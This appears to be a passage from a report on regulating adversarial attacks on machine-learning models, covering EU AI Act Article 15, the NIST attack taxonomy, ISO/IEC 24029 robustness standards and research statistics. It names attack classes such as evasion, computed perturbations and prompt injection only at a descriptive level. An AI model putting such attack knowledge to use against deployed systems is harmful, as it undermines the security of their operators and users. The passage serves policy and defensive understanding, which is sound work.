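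The passage on adversarial examples, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks. It defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. This is broader than the usual research definition because it doesn't require the change to be small, or even an original input to exist. It would cover a stretched logo, a computed perturbation and arguably the moves that beat KataGo.

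The Act treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity problem, not a robustness problem. According to a non-binding summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Machine-learning researchers use the word for both this resilience and resistance to adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by Nolte and colleagues, distinguishes adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns data that differ from the training data. If the phishing detector were a high-risk system, its many failures on unfamiliar pages would presumably be a robustness problem, and a computed perturbation would be a cybersecurity problem. An altered logo could be either, depending on its designer's intent.

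It is much less clear what a developer must test. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a German research institute's compliance guide, suggests documenting accuracy and error rates and keeping reports of robustness and cybersecurity tests, but it is an interpretation, not law. The legal article itself doesn't specify a norm, a perturbation budget, an attack or a minimum accuracy. A network can look robust under a one-step attack and fail under a stronger one, so a developer could report a true but flattering figure by using the weaker attack. If the budget is too large, a perturbation can change the right answer, and the test could then penalise a model for correctly changing its output.

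Article 15 leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods that have yet to be developed. Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in the article and in the separate provisions for general-purpose models, and they want their analysis to inform the technical standards. Until those standards exist, developers and regulators must decide case by case what is "appropriate".

### The NIST taxonomy and the ISO standards

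The American standards institute NIST provides a common vocabulary for attacks but does not set how robust a model must be. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. For predictive systems such as classifiers, it lists evasion and black-box evasion among the attacks that make a model's output wrong. For generative systems, the list includes prompt injection but not evasion, which fits the difference between altering an input's surface and adding an instruction to it.

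The taxonomy is voluntary and sets no legal standard. It also includes no recommended level of risk, since that depends on the application. A developer can use it to check that a test plan covers the known types of attack and to learn the limits of common defences, but has to find the perturbation budget and the required accuracy elsewhere.

Vassilev and colleagues introduce the subject with "well-known cases" in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes, models mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, and face-recognition systems misidentify people wearing glasses. All of these were demonstrations by researchers. A reader who took them for accidents or crimes would get a very different idea of the danger than the incident records support.

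The ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, surveys ways to assess it. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to select and apply formal methods, the kind of mathematical proof that produces a certificate. A developer still has to choose the property to prove, including the range of inputs over which the model's answer should stay the same.

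### Research attention as a measure

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 1,549 papers accepted at the four leading computer-security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and classed 88 of them, or 5.7%, as adversarial machine learning. This is a substantial share for one topic, but a single figure for three years doesn't show whether it was growing. The number of case studies in ATLAS rose by about a third between the two vendors' counts in 2025 and 2026, which is a rough indication of more recent growth. However, the case studies cover every kind of attack on AI systems, and their number depends on what people submit and what MITRE accepts.

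Neither number measures harm. Researchers choose problems they can study, and an image classifier with public parameters is far easier to obtain than a company's spam filter. Of the 88 papers, 78 considered only deep learning, although Facebook's detector combines it with simpler methods. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted the human effort an attack or defence requires. So a paper can describe a real weakness without showing that anyone would profit from exploiting it.
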